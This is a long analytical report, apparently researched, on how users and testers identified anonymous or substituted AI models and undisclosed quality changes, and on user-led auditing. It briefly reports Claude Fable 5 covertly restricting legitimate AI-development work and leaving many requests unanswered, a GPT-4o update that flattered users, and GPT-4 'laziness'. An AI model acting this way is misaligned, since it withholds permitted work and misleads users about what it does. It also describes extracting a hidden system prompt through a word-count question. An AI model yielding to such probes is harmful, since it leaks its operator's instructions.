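Ox Alpha appeared on August 20, 2026, on OpenRouter and in OpenCode, an open-source programming agent. It accepted text, images and video. OpenCode promised a week of nearly unlimited free use and said the anonymous provider could handle 100 trillion tokens a day.

A day later, 凤凰网's *又蹭牛来！神秘大模型Ox Alpha匿名上线* (2026) named two favourites, Xiaomi and Zhipu (the Chinese company now called Z.ai). The main argument for Xiaomi was that it had run an earlier preview, Hunter Alpha. An error in how Ox Alpha split text also reportedly matched one in Xiaomi's MiMo 2.5. According to DEJAN's *Ox Alpha is GLM*, other people suspected Google because several of its employees had suddenly started posting vague hints.

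Some people guessed only the region a model came from. *Хто стоїть за новою ШІ «стелс-моделлю» Ox Alpha* (Сизов, 2026) describes one Reddit thread in which users insisted the model couldn't be Chinese and another in which they expressed "high confidence" that it was. On August 24 a Mastodon user, hrbrmstr (2026), reported trying Ox Alpha in a workflow that reviews a daily report and adjusts database queries. hrbrmstr found that it did fine, though it was weaker at SQL than other leading models, and really didn't think it came from an Asia-Pacific lab. The same workflow also seems to have run Z.ai's GLM-5.3, a close relative of Ox Alpha. If so, hrbrmstr got the region wrong even after using both models for the same job in the same harness.

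Technical evidence supported the Microsoft theory. The technology site tbreak reported that the researcher Robert Lukoszko had analysed how Ox Alpha splits text, matched the pattern to Microsoft's Phi and MAI models, and ruled out the leading Chinese labs. *What we know about preview model Ox Alpha*, a DeepLearning.AI newsletter, reported that the model used cl100k_base, an OpenAI vocabulary, and that this had shifted speculation towards Microsoft. Constantin (2026), in *A free AI model is winning over developers*, still named Z.ai as the leading theory on August 22, but quoted the analyst Andrew Curran as saying that people seemed "less sure of anything" than the night before.

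### Token counts, video clips and error messages

The case that Ox Alpha came from Z.ai's GLM family rested mostly on repeatable measurements. Testers sent the same passages to Ox Alpha and to known models and compared the token counts, which reflect each model's vocabulary. In one set of 11 tests described by 凤凰网, Ox Alpha's counts matched GLM's on all 11, and no other company's model matched on more than four. In one test with numbers, the count was 29 tokens for both Ox Alpha and GLM, but 98 for DeepSeek.

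李's *神秘AI模型编程测试超越GPT-5.6和Claude* describes a longer investigation by the developer Ben Davis. Ox Alpha's token count differed from GLM-5.3's by exactly 75 on all 25 prompts, which suggests a shared vocabulary and a hidden instruction. DEJAN, a search marketing company, later recovered a 56-word hidden instruction, which could account for most of the difference.

Davis also sent four video clips. Software converts video into tokens before a language model processes it, and companies do this differently. Ox Alpha used exactly as many tokens for each clip as GLM-5V-Turbo, Z.ai's model for images and video, while Xiaomi's and Alibaba's models used a clearly different method. Like GLM-5V, Ox Alpha did not accept audio, whereas Xiaomi's MiMo v2.5 does. On August 21 Davis was "99% sure" that Ox Alpha was a GLM model.

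Another developer, unclecode, built a browser tool called modelprint that sends nine technical probes to a service and compares the responses with those of known models. Riley (2026) reports in *Nobody knows who built AI coding model Ox Alpha* that Ox Alpha matched GLM-5.3 on six of the nine, including all four token counts. No other company's best candidate matched more than two of the token counts. But unclecode warned in the tool's documentation that "Matching fingerprints prove shared infrastructure, not identity", since a lab can serve two different models on the same system.

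Matching token counts can also point to the wrong company, because a shared vocabulary is evidence of the base model but not of who fine-tuned it. Harvey, which makes AI for lawyers, had just built its Tenet model on Moonshot's Kimi K3. If Harvey had released Tenet anonymously, its token counts would probably have pointed to Moonshot.

Details of how Ox Alpha ran helped narrow this down. 凤凰网 reports that Z.ai had restricted the settings developers could change on GLM-5.3 two days before Ox Alpha appeared with almost the same restrictions. Tabbit's *Jonathan Turner* (2026) summarises an article from August 25 that found Ox Alpha's error messages identical to GLM-5.3's, including the code numbers. Error messages were among the first things OpenRouter had disguised for Quasar Alpha the year before.

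Token counts misled the people who suspected Microsoft, probably because models with different vocabularies can still split a lot of text the same way. In the comparison that Tabbit summarises, Ox Alpha's counts matched GLM-5.3's on all 50 strings, but they also matched MiMo's on 18. A handful of matching counts is therefore much weaker evidence than it looks. If the strings were independent, a model that matches 36% of them would match four out of four about one time in 60, but 11 out of 11 only about one time in 76,000.

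DEJAN instead got the model to name itself. Its testers asked how many words were in the previous message, and the model quoted its hidden instruction while counting them. The instruction was to call itself "ox-alpha", from an undisclosed organisation. When the testers pasted the instruction back as an ordinary message, the model replied that it was GLM, made by Z.ai, which was better evidence than an answer of "ChatGPT" would have been.

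DEJAN also compared Ox Alpha's writing with that of five candidate models, using file compression. A program such as gzip saves space by storing repeated phrases only once, so two texts with similar wording take up less space together than two with different wording. For texts *x* and *y*, the distance is

distance = (*C*(*xy*) − the smaller of *C*(*x*) and *C*(*y*)) / the larger of *C*(*x*) and *C*(*y*)

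where *C* is the compressed size and *xy* is the two texts joined together. The method attributed seven of 14 samples to GLM-5.3. Guessing would do at least that well only about 1% of the time, so the wording did contain some evidence. But half of the samples still looked more like another company's model, and a user who read only one of them would have had little to go on.

### The answer

Z.ai revealed on August 26 that Ox Alpha was GLM-5.3-Flash, the first model in the GLM-5 series designed from the start to handle more than text, according to Yicai Global's *Z.AI Says Chinese Firm Is Behind Mysterious Model Ox Alpha* (2026). Davis, unclecode and DEJAN had all guessed the right model family.

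They could not have named the exact model because Z.ai hadn't announced it, but Davis was also wrong about what kind of model it was. He expected a new flagship with about 744 billion parameters, partly because Ox Alpha produced text at nearly the same speed as GLM-5V-Turbo. Ox Alpha had roughly 370 billion, half as many as GLM-5.2, and Z.ai had designed it to be cheap to run.

Davis had also been impressed by Ox Alpha's programming. It passed eight of the first ten tasks he tried, more than GLM-5.3 usually does, and he took this as a sign of a next-generation model. But eight out of ten is compatible with a true success rate from 44% to 97%. When Davis ran the full set of tasks, Ox Alpha scored about the same as GPT-5.6 Sol at a medium setting. According to DEJAN, other users had told each other that Ox Alpha had a "big model feel". Like Davis, they seem to have inferred size from quality,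 which is risky because newer small models can outperform older large ones. Z.ai says, for example, that GLM-5.3-Flash beats GLM-5.2 despite being half the size.

### Earlier previews

The evidence about Quasar Alpha was also mainly technical. *Quasar Alpha*, by the programming-agent maker Kilo Code, listed five clues that pointed to OpenAI, including a "name" field that only OpenAI and xAI used and an ID in OpenAI's format that remained in the service's records despite OpenRouter's efforts to disguise the IDs. Kilo Code concluded that either OpenAI owned the model or someone was trying very hard to imitate OpenAI's service. Some people guessed a specific model, o4-mini. On April 14, OpenRouter's *Quasar Alpha and Optimus Alpha Reveal* (2025) announced that Quasar Alpha and a second preview, Optimus Alpha, had both been OpenAI's GPT-4.1.

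The best-known guess about Hunter Alpha, that it was DeepSeek V4, was wrong. On March 18, about a week after the model appeared, Creative Collaboration's *Mystery AI model Hunter Alpha may be DeepSeek V4 in disguise* (2026) described a "speculative frenzy". It also reported that the benchmark tester Umur Ozkul thought DeepSeek V4 unlikely because Hunter Alpha's architecture seemed different from that of DeepSeek's existing systems. Intelligibberish's *Hunter and Healer Alpha* (2026) considered both DeepSeek and Zhipu. No poll shows how many users believed the DeepSeek theory, but it dominated the headlines. Later that month, Xiaomi said the model was an early version of its MiMo-V2-Pro.

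Five months after the correction, the DeepLearning.AI newsletter still wrongly described Hunter Alpha as the debut of DeepSeek V4, and gave this as a reason to consider DeepSeek as the developer of Ox Alpha.

| Preview | Main guess before the answer | Evidence | Answer | Days until the answer | Right maker? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quasar Alpha, April 2025 | OpenAI | ID format, a field in the API, similar outputs | OpenAI's GPT-4.1 | 11 | Yes |
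| Pony Alpha, February 2026 | No known dated guess | – | Z.ai's GLM-5 | Not known | – |
| Hunter Alpha, March 2026 | DeepSeek V4 | Patterns in the model's behaviour | Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Pro | At most 23 | No |
| Elephant Alpha, April 2026 | No known dated guess | – | Ling-2.6-flash, from Ant's Inclusion AI | Not known | – |
| Ox Alpha, August 2026 | Z.ai's GLM | Token counts, video encoding, server settings | Z.ai's GLM-5.3-Flash | 6 | Yes |

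xAI and Nvidia have also tested models anonymously on OpenRouter, according to 极客公园, but without dated guesses there is nothing to score.

### Style or probes

None of these correct guesses was based on style alone. Kilo Code's clues included a statistical grouping of models by their outputs, but the ID and the API field were much more specific. Davis counted about 1.3 emoji per thousand characters in Ox Alpha's replies, close to the rate for GLM and Qwen models, while Claude, GPT-5.6 and Grok used almost none. A user could notice the difference in emoji use without tools, but it would still leave at least two companies to choose between, and an instruction not to use emoji could remove the clue.

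Ox Alpha was probably a hard test for anyone relying on style, because the best AI judges in the study by Desai and colleagues mistook most of GLM-5.3's texts for Claude's. Someone who knew Claude's style well might therefore have concluded that Ox Alpha was American. This could explain why some people were so sure that it wasn't Chinese, though one of them, hrbrmstr, gave no reason.

Technical probes did better, but they don't rely on recognizing a model from experience. A developer who had never used GLM could have sent Davis's 25 prompts and compared the token counts. Experience did help testers choose what to test, since they had to know that companies encode video and format errors differently. The probes also required direct access to the model, and a customer who sees only the finished work of someone else's agent usually has no token counts or raw error messages to examine.

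### Guesses nobody counted

Getting two of three makers right is better than luck would normally produce. With ten equally likely makers, random guessing would get at least two right only about 3% of the time. But the makers weren't equally likely, and three previews that attracted a lot of attention are a poor sample.

Most people's guesses also went unrecorded. Ox Alpha processed about 23 trillion tokens on OpenRouter in the seven days to August 25, and only a tiny number of its users can have published a guess. Many others may have recognised GLM and said nothing, or guessed wrong in private. People who guessed right also have more reason to mention it again afterwards.

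The published guesses weren't independent of each other either. The article that Tabbit summarises reused measurements from four other testers, including Davis and unclecode, so it added an argument but no new data. Several news sites repeated the same Microsoft theory. Ten articles about a model may therefore contain only two or three separate attempts to identify it.

Some guesses also relied on hints unrelated to the model's output. 凤凰网 pointed out that the name Ox Alpha echoed a popular Chinese catchphrase, and Z.ai had already tested GLM-5 under the name Pony Alpha. In *Horizon Alpha Launch*, an anonymous record of a Discord chat in July 2025, an OpenRouter employee teased users about a coming preview, and one of them declared that the delay alone proved it was OpenAI's. Nobody in the chat could have recognised Horizon Alpha's style, because the model hadn't come out yet.

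OpenRouter could run a much better trial at little cost. Before revealing who made a preview model, it could ask a random sample of the model's users to name the maker, say how sure they are and give their reasons. It could then use its records of which models those users had run before to check whether people who had used a company's earlier models were better at recognising the new one.

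## Products whose model was hidden or changed

Unlike users of an anonymous preview, who know the model's identity is being withheld and can expect to learn it within weeks, customers of an ordinary product see a model name in the menu and have no reason to doubt it until something looks wrong. The cases below became public because somebody complained or happened to look closely, so they are a poor guide to how often companies hide or change a model. They are more useful for showing what users noticed first and what evidence settled the question.

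### Reflection 70B

Matt Shumer, head of the writing-software company HyperWrite, released the model Reflection 70B on September 5, 2024, and called it the best open-source model in the world. He said he had fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3.1 to notice and correct its own mistakes.

People who downloaded the weights soon found them worse than advertised. The testing firm Artificial Analysis scored them below Llama 3.1 itself on a standard test of knowledge. Developers on LocalLLaMA, a Reddit forum, compared the weights with Meta's and concluded that the base model was the older Llama 3. Shumer blamed a faulty upload and gave some testers API access to another version, which did better.

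Within about three days of the launch, people on the forum suspected that this API was running Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They reported that it dropped the word "Claude" from its replies, even when they asked it to repeat the word. Some also capped the number of tokens in a reply and found that the text broke off where Claude's did, a point that depends on the model's vocabulary.

Shumer apologised on September 10 for getting ahead of himself. In early October Sahil Chaudhary, whose company Glaive had supplied the training data, published an account of what had gone wrong, along with data and code. He said a bug in the evaluation code had inflated some scores, and he denied serving Claude. Anyone could check the complaint about quality, because the weights were public. The missing word is hard to explain innocently, but the claim about Claude concerned a temporary service that nobody could test afterwards.

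### Composer 2

Cursor makes a code editor whose agents can run on several companies' models. On March 19, 2026, it released Composer 2 as its own model. In the launch post, Cursor credited the improvement to further training and did not name a base model.

The next day, a developer called Fynn was debugging Cursor's API when a response gave the model's name as "kimi-k2p5-rl-0317-s515-fast". Fynn commented, "at least rename the model ID". *What Cursor Didn't Say About Composer 2* (Heloir Yan, 2026) describes how this identifier spoiled the launch. The first part of the identifier refers to Kimi K2.5, a model with public weights from Moonshot. "rl" stands for reinforcement learning, which is training by reward, and "0317" looks like March 17, two days before the launch.

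The identifier alone was not proof, because engineers sometimes leave an old one on a new model. Yulun Du, Moonshot's head of pretraining, then compared how Composer 2 and Moonshot's model split text into tokens and found no difference. He concluded that Composer 2 was "almost certainly the result of further fine-tuning of our model". Lee Robinson, Cursor's vice president of developer education, first acknowledged that Composer 2 was built on an open-source model without saying which one, then named Kimi K2.5 under pressure. This all took about a day.

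Du correctly identified the model's origin, but he also publicly asked why Cursor wasn't respecting Kimi's licence or paying fees, and he was apparently wrong to assume this. Moonshot's official account then congratulated Cursor and explained that Cursor used Kimi through the hosting company Fireworks AI under an "authorized commercial partnership" (statement reproduced in Willison, 2026). Du was an expert with inside knowledge of the base model, but he could not tell from the technical evidence whether Cursor had permission to use it.

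The licence requires any product with more than $20 million in monthly revenue to display the name "Kimi K2.5" prominently. Heloir Yan puts Cursor's revenue at about $2 billion a year, roughly eight times that threshold. Robinson said that Cursor complied through its agreement with Fireworks, but it is unclear whether such an agreement can replace a notice in Cursor's own interface.

eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026) reports that Robinson also said only about a quarter of the compute behind the final model had gone into the base. That figure measures how much training Cursor did, not how much of Kimi's behaviour remained. It would therefore be misleading to say that Composer 2 is Kimi K2.5, but accurate to say that it was built on Kimi K2.5, whatever the share of compute.

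Cursor co-founder Aman Sanger admitted that the company should have mentioned Kimi in the Composer 2 launch post and promised to be clearer about future models, according to *Cursor Confirms Composer 2 Built on Moonshot’s Kimi K2.5 After Community Discovery* from Particle.news. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that Cursor also built the next version, Composer 2.5, on Kimi K2.5.

As far as is known, style played no part in exposing Composer 2, and Fynn wasn't trying to identify the model. The case doesn't show whether users could have recognised Kimi, because the identifier came out before most of them had spent a day with the product. Recognising it would have been difficult, though, since Cursor had trained the model extensively and ran it in its own harness.

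### Claude behind DeepSeek and Kimi

In July 2026, users alleged that DeepSeek's API was sending some of their hard prompts to Claude Fable 5. Two months later, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) partly supported them. It accuses DeepSeek of secretly passing some customers' requests to Claude and collecting the exchanges to train its own models. Anthropic makes Claude, so it has a strong interest in the matter.

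According to Anthropic, DeepSeek searched incoming requests for text that reveals a coding harness, such as Claude Code or OpenCode, tagged the users of those harnesses, and relayed requests from some of them to Claude Opus. If this is true, the users were right that Claude was answering but named the wrong Claude model. As Desai and colleagues found with AI judges, a company's style is much easier to recognise than an exact version.

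The users may also have misunderstood how DeepSeek chose the requests. Someone who uses Claude Code for difficult programming jobs and an ordinary chat window for easy questions would see Claude mainly on hard prompts, even if DeepSeek did not choose requests by difficulty.

Selecting requests this way would also make the practice hard to detect. A tester who sent plain questions to DeepSeek's API would probably have reached DeepSeek's own model and found nothing wrong. A better test would have sent each question twice, once with the harness's instructions and once without, though those instructions can themselves change a model's answers. Two honest users could also have disagreed about whether Claude was answering, because DeepSeek allegedly relayed requests from only some of the tagged users.

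Anthropic similarly accuses Moonshot of relaying almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude through 5,380 fraudulent accounts over ten days and displaying Claude's answers as Kimi's. That is only five or six requests per account per day, few enough for each account to resemble an ordinary customer's. One affected customer, an engineer, was using Kimi to build an internal system for a Chinese state-owned company. Anthropic says this engineer "had no way of knowing" that the requests went to Claude. A change in style might have been noticeable, but the engineer would have had little reason to look for one.

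If the accusation is true, some customers who asked "Kimi" for its name during the relaying could have received a truthful answer from Claude, which complicates the usual explanation for models that give the wrong name. A commentary on the website China-US Focus, written before late April 2026, discusses Kimi saying "I'm Claude" and includes an answer in which Claude attributes this to the user's settings or prompt. Training on Claude's text is another possible explanation.

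Anthropic is well placed to see what reached its servers, including text that customers wrote to another company's model. But outsiders can't check its records, as with its reports of distillation. A new test of DeepSeek's API couldn't confirm or refute Anthropic's account either, because Anthropic says it has disrupted the traffic.

China's internet regulator is investigating whether DeepSeek and Moonshot sent sensitive user data to Claude, according to The Information's *China Probes DeepSeek, Moonshot Over Potential Data Leaks to Anthropic*. Stan (2026) reports in *China is investigating the AI labs Anthropic named* that regulators summoned all seven companies that Anthropic had accused and questioned staff at DeepSeek and Moonshot. Neither DeepSeek nor Moonshot had commented publicly by September 22, and the regulator had not decided on any penalty.

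China's Ministry of Commerce has rejected American claims that Chinese companies distil US models, but it was responding to accusations about how Moonshot trained Kimi K3. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, published a translation of the statement as *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*. The statement doesn't resolve whether customers received Claude's answers. The claim about DeepSeek therefore remains an allegation, which one side has supported in detail and the other hasn't answered.

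Anthropic says that Xiaomi saved customers' conversations with its own MiMo models and later replayed them to Claude to produce training data. MiMo wrote the answers that customers saw, so even correctly identifying the model would not have revealed where their data went.

### Three bugs at Anthropic

In August 2025, a growing number of users complained that Claude's answers had got worse. Some suspected Anthropic of lowering quality to cope with demand. On September 17 the company denied this in *A postmortem of three recent issues* and attributed the problems to three bugs.

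The first bug began on August 5 and sent some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for much longer inputs. At first it affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On August 29, a routine change in how Anthropic distributed traffic increased the share, which peaked at 16% during one hour on August 31. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code in this period had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server.

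The other two bugs both began on August 25 and affected how the servers picked tokens. One occasionally inserted Thai or Chinese characters into English replies, or obvious errors into code. The other made some servers skip the most probable next token.

Anthropic says its evaluations did not detect the problems users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The bugs also produced different symptoms on different platforms, so the complaints seemed inconsistent. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations where users had seen the problems.

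An average can hide such a fault. Suppose Claude normally completes 80% of a set of tasks, but only 60% on the wrong server. If 0.8% of requests go to that server, the overall success rate falls by 0.16 percentage points, which nobody would notice. If 16% go there, it falls by 3.2 points, but two runs of 500 different tasks would differ by at least that much about one time in five by chance alone. A user whose requests all went to the wrong server would see the full 20-point drop.

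Some users were in roughly that position because, once one request had gone to the wrong server, later requests from the same conversation tended to go there too. One developer could therefore have received poor responses for an afternoon while a colleague with the same subscription noticed nothing.

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o flatter users and agree with them too readily, and it began withdrawing the update three days later. OpenAI later wrote that some expert testers had said before the release that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but the company went ahead because its evaluations and a trial with a small number of users looked good. The testers knew they were trying a new version, so this wasn't blind recognition, but they noticed something the tests had missed.

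### When another model answers

In late September 2025, some ChatGPT subscribers who had chosen GPT-4o noticed that certain replies, especially those about emotional subjects, seemed to come from a different model. A few examined the data passing between ChatGPT and their browsers and found model names such as "gpt-5-chat-safety". Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed within days that OpenAI was testing a system that sent individual messages on sensitive and emotional topics to GPT-5 or a reasoning model.

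OpenAI had announced on September 2 that it would soon switch models in some conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress. But users who hadn't read the announcement still saw GPT-4o in the menu. The people who complained were right that another model was answering them, and the model names in the network data showed this more clearly than the change in tone. They could still dispute OpenAI's judgement about which messages needed special treatment.

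A similar dispute arose at Perplexity, an AI search company that lets subscribers choose among several companies' models. In November 2025, users who had selected Claude Sonnet 4.5 found data in their browsers showing that cheaper models, such as Claude Haiku, had written some of the answers. Perplexity's chief executive, Aravind Srinivas, replied on Reddit that the service switched models when the chosen one was overloaded or returned an error. He said a bug had made the label under the answer show the wrong model, and that Perplexity had fixed it.

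The browser data gave users good evidence that a different model had answered, but it couldn't show why. Those who accused Perplexity of secretly saving money had almost no evidence of that motive. Srinivas's explanation is plausible, but outsiders would have needed Perplexity's own records to check it.

### Covert limits on Claude Fable 5

In June 2026, AI researchers and developers accused Anthropic of "secret sabotage" over hidden limits on what Claude Fable 5 would do in the development of advanced language models (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*). Anthropic apologised within two days and said it would make the limits visible, but it kept them in place (The Next Web, 2026).

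Checking the model's identity could fail to reveal hidden limits like these. If Fable 5 writes a deliberately restricted answer, the label "Fable 5" is still correct, and a user who recognises its style will be falsely reassured.

The automatic checks that move some Fable requests to an Opus model complicated benchmarking. According to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, a newsletter article from DeepLearning.AI, Claude Code recorded each switch to Claude Opus 4.8 in a separate log entry rather than in the answer, so people running benchmarks had to search the logs to see which tasks Fable had done. Without this search, they could have published a score for Fable that included tasks done by Opus.

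*I Paid Premium Price for the Best AI Model on the Market* reports one developer's log of 42 requests over four days. Fable did not answer 69% of them. With so few requests, the rate for that developer's kind of work could plausibly be anywhere from 54% to 81%. The rate was probably much lower for most people, because the developer's requests included a security audit and repairs to a login system, which are likely to trigger cybersecurity checks.

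A log like this is still much better evidence than a general impression that Fable "often" disappears, because the developer recorded every request when sending it, including those Fable answered without trouble.

### Did GPT-4 get worse?

In the spring and early summer of 2023, many users complained that GPT-4 had become faster but less intelligent. On July 13, Peter Welinder, then a vice president at OpenAI, denied that the company had made it "dumber". He suggested that people noticed more faults as they used the model more heavily.

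Five days later, Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou released *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, which seemed to prove the users right. They compared the March and June versions of GPT-4 on the same questions. The model's accuracy in judging whether 500 numbers were prime fell from 97.6% to 2.4%. The share of its programming answers that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%.

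Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, objected that all 500 numbers were prime, so a model that always answered "prime" would have scored 100% and one that always answered "composite" would have scored zero. When they tried composite numbers, they found that the March version nearly always answered "prime" and the June version nearly always answered "composite". The model's default answer had changed, but this was not evidence that it had lost mathematical ability.

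They had a similar objection to the programming test. The June version often put formatting marks around its code. The marks made the code display neatly in a chat window but stopped it from running when the researchers submitted the whole reply. The researchers had not checked whether the code inside the marks was correct.

Chen and colleagues later revised the test to include both prime and composite numbers. GPT-4's accuracy still fell from 84% to 51% by June, about what guessing would achieve. They attributed part of the decline to the June version being less likely to follow an instruction to reason step by step. The criticism therefore removed the most dramatic result but did not rule out a decline.

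The dispute established that GPT-4's behavior had changed, but not that the model had declined in general. The change mattered to users whose programs depended on a particular format. But such a user could have noticed the new formatting, found that a program no longer worked, and wrongly concluded that GPT-4 had become worse at programming. Welinder's explanation could also account for many of the complaints, but nobody tested it on the people who made them.

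### Complaints that nobody could confirm

In late 2023, users complained that GPT-4 had become lazy, giving them parts of a program and telling them to write the rest. OpenAI said on December 7 that it had heard the complaints but had not updated the model since November 11. It added that model behaviour could be unpredictable and that it was looking into a fix.

Some users proposed that the model had learned from its training data that people work less in December. Rob Lynch, a developer, tested this by giving GPT-4 Turbo the same programming request many times, with either a May or a December date in the system prompt. The December replies were about 5% shorter on average, and Lynch reported that the difference was statistically significant. The researcher Ian Arawjo repeated the experiment and found no significant difference.

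In January 2024 OpenAI released a version that it said would reduce this "laziness". The company accepted that there was something to improve, but that didn't confirm a sudden change in December. The model might have been leaving programs unfinished since early November, with more people noticing as complaints spread.

Claude users made similar complaints about Claude 3.5 Sonnet in August 2024. Anthropic's Alex Albert replied that an initial investigation had found no widespread problem and that the company had not changed the model or the system that ran it. No public evidence has contradicted him. Such denials still warrant some caution, because the bugs of the following summer showed that a company's tests can miss a fault that affects only some customers.

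### Whether users notice better than they explain

In the table, "explanation" means what many users said was going on, though others in each case may have disagreed with them.

| Case | Users' explanation | What later came out | Most useful evidence | Time to an answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflection 70B, 2024 | Weights worse than advertised; API ran Claude | Right about the weights; Chaudhary denied the rest | Public weights, a missing word, token limits | About four weeks for the fullest account |
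| Composer 2, 2026 | Built on Kimi K2.5 | Right | A model identifier and matching tokens | About a day |
| DeepSeek, 2026 | Fable 5 answered hard prompts | Anthropic says Opus did, for some users of coding harnesses | Anthropic's records | Unsettled |
| Claude, 2025 | Anthropic lowered quality to save capacity | Three bugs, according to Anthropic | The company's investigation | Six weeks from the first bug |
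| GPT-4o, 2025 | GPT-5 wrote some replies | Right | Model names in network data | Days |
| Perplexity, 2025 | A cheaper model wrote some answers | Right | Model names in browser data | Not known exactly |
| Claude Code, 2026 | A cheaper or weaker model | Three changes to the product around the model | The company's investigation | Weeks |
| GPT-4, 2023 | The model got worse | Behaviour changed; a general decline unproved | Comparison of two dated versions | Unsettled |
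| GPT-4, late 2023 | The model got lazier | OpenAI later tried to reduce this; cause unknown | None that settled it | Unsettled |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 2024 | The model got worse | Anthropic found no widespread problem | None that settled it | Unsettled |

Users seem to have been better at noticing changes than at explaining them. In five of the seven cases about a change (all but the first three in the table), something had clearly changed. Users correctly explained only two of those five, GPT-4o and Perplexity, and in both they could read the other model's name in data sent to their browsers.

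But a user who complains that "something changed" can easily be right by chance, because AI companies constantly adjust their models, instructions and servers, and a large product always has some dissatisfied users. If a company made a noticeable change in half of all weeks, someone who complained in randomly chosen weeks would be right half the time. Confirming that a change came before a complaint is therefore weak evidence that the user had noticed it.

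The timing of complaints is better evidence. Anthropic says that negative reports rose sharply on August 29, 2025, the day the traffic change made its first bug much worse, though it didn't immediately connect the two. A jump in complaints on the day of an unannounced change is unlikely to be a coincidence, but two other bugs were active by then and could have contributed. The complaints about GPT-4 in 2023 have no clear starting date, so it is much harder to tell whether users were reacting to the June version, growing more familiar with the model, or influencing each other.

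The kind of evidence that settled a case depended on the claim. A technical trace identified the model in the cases of Composer 2, GPT-4o and Perplexity. This could happen quickly because a single model name can rule out every other candidate. No such trace was available for the quality problems at Anthropic. Only the company could see which server had handled a request or which change it had released that morning, so outsiders mostly had to accept its account.

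Some cases also became public only because the company was careless. Moonshot could have discovered Composer 2's vocabulary at any time, but people looked because Fynn found a name in an API response. If Cursor had renamed the model before the launch, its users might have discussed how good Composer 2 was for months without anyone asking what it was made from.

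## Frontline users as an audit channel

People who suspect that a company has changed the model behind an agent usually complain on social media. Their posts can draw attention to a real fault, but they don't show how many users noticed nothing, and each post may prompt others. An organised channel could collect the same suspicions so that someone can count and check them. No known scheme does this for model identity, but researchers have studied how ordinary users find other faults in software, such as racial bias.

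### Faults that specialists missed

In September 2020, a Twitter user posted a picture of himself next to a Black colleague, and Twitter's automatic cropping showed only him in the preview. He flipped the picture and got the same result. Other users then put the American politicians Mitch McConnell and Barack Obama at opposite ends of a long picture, and the preview showed McConnell whichever end he was at. When someone suggested that his red tie was the reason, users swapped the ties, and the preview still showed McConnell. Twitter said it had tested the software for bias before using it.

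*Everyday Algorithm Auditing* (Shen, DeVos et al., 2021) describes this and 14 similar cases in which people investigated software they were using for something else. It also mentions a company whose team spent months removing gender and racial bias from an image-captioning program. After launch, users found that it labelled mosques and synagogues as churches. The team had looked for the kinds of bias it already had in mind, while users knew what was in their own pictures.

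Publicity was a poor guide to whether users were right. Many small business owners accused the review site Yelp of hiding good reviews of businesses that refused to buy advertising. The dispute led to lawsuits and a lot of news coverage, but nobody proved the bias. Guests on Booking.com noticed that a hotel still got 2.5 out of 10 when they gave it the lowest mark on every question. Few people heard about this, but the guests were right, and the site later lowered the minimum to 1.

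In *End-User Audits* (2022), Lam, Gordon and colleagues tested whether software could help people do this more systematically. They asked 17 people without technical training to audit Perspective API, which rates how toxic online comments are. Each person rated about 20 comments, and a model then predicted how that person would rate a much larger set (Stanford HAI, *A DIY Approach to Algorithmic Audits*, 2022). The software showed where Perspective disagreed with those predictions, so the person could look for a pattern and write a report. Each audit took about half an hour. Participants found the same problems that experts had found, as well as some that had received little attention. For example, Perspective missed veiled hate and flagged slurs that the targeted groups have reclaimed.

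These results are good evidence that users notice symptoms that specialists miss, but much weaker evidence that users can identify a hidden cause. Anyone could see the missing face on Twitter or the wrong total on Booking.com, and members of a group are authorities on what insults it. Yelp's users had to infer how a secret filter worked, which is closer to guessing the model behind an agent, and they never proved their theory.

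### Where users can report today

In 2025, Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed better ways for outsiders to report flaws in AI systems. According to *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2025), the proposal includes a survey of disclosure methods, a legal overview and a sample reporting process. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a new reporting system based partly on that proposal and compares 12 existing ones, run by AI companies, security organisations and incident databases.

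Only three of the 12 let people report anonymously. Most ask for the model's name but not for its version or how the person accessed it, although AI companies told the researchers that they need both. Someone who suspects a substitution can't be sure of the model's name. None of the 12 is known to have a category for a wrong or undisclosed model.

A user could probably report a suspected substitution through FLARE-AI, which accepts any kind of flaw and requires only six answers. But Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre released it on July 1 as a demonstration that delivers reports to only a few organisations (*AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, 2026). One recipient is the CERT Coordination Center, a long-established security team. Its experts review each report and contact the affected companies if they think it warranted, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers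 Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*.

Official schemes mostly rely on AI companies to report on themselves. In October 2026 the White House put a senior defence official in charge of designing a process for laboratories to report breaches, hacks and other incidents (Hoefer 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* argues that existing rules don't reliably ensure that companies report incidents or that anyone independent investigates them. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang 2026) calls for independent reporting that also covers agents and open models. These schemes and proposals all concern dangerous behaviour, so a company may cheat its customers by quietly serving a cheaper model without causing anything they would count as an incident.

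Two informal projects come closer. Code Canary, which Benenson launched in March (*Introducing*, 2026), pools developers' ratings without seeing their code. The website gotnerfed keeps a public log of unannounced changes by 23 companies to things such as prices, usage limits and model quality. Both could help show that a service has changed, but neither is designed to identify the model. gotnerfed's *Silent AI vendor changes, week ending 2026-11-29* (2026) gives an 81% chance that Google would change something about Gemini in the next 30 days, based on how often it had done so before. A complaint that Gemini has changed could therefore easily be right by luck.

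### Adding up weak reports

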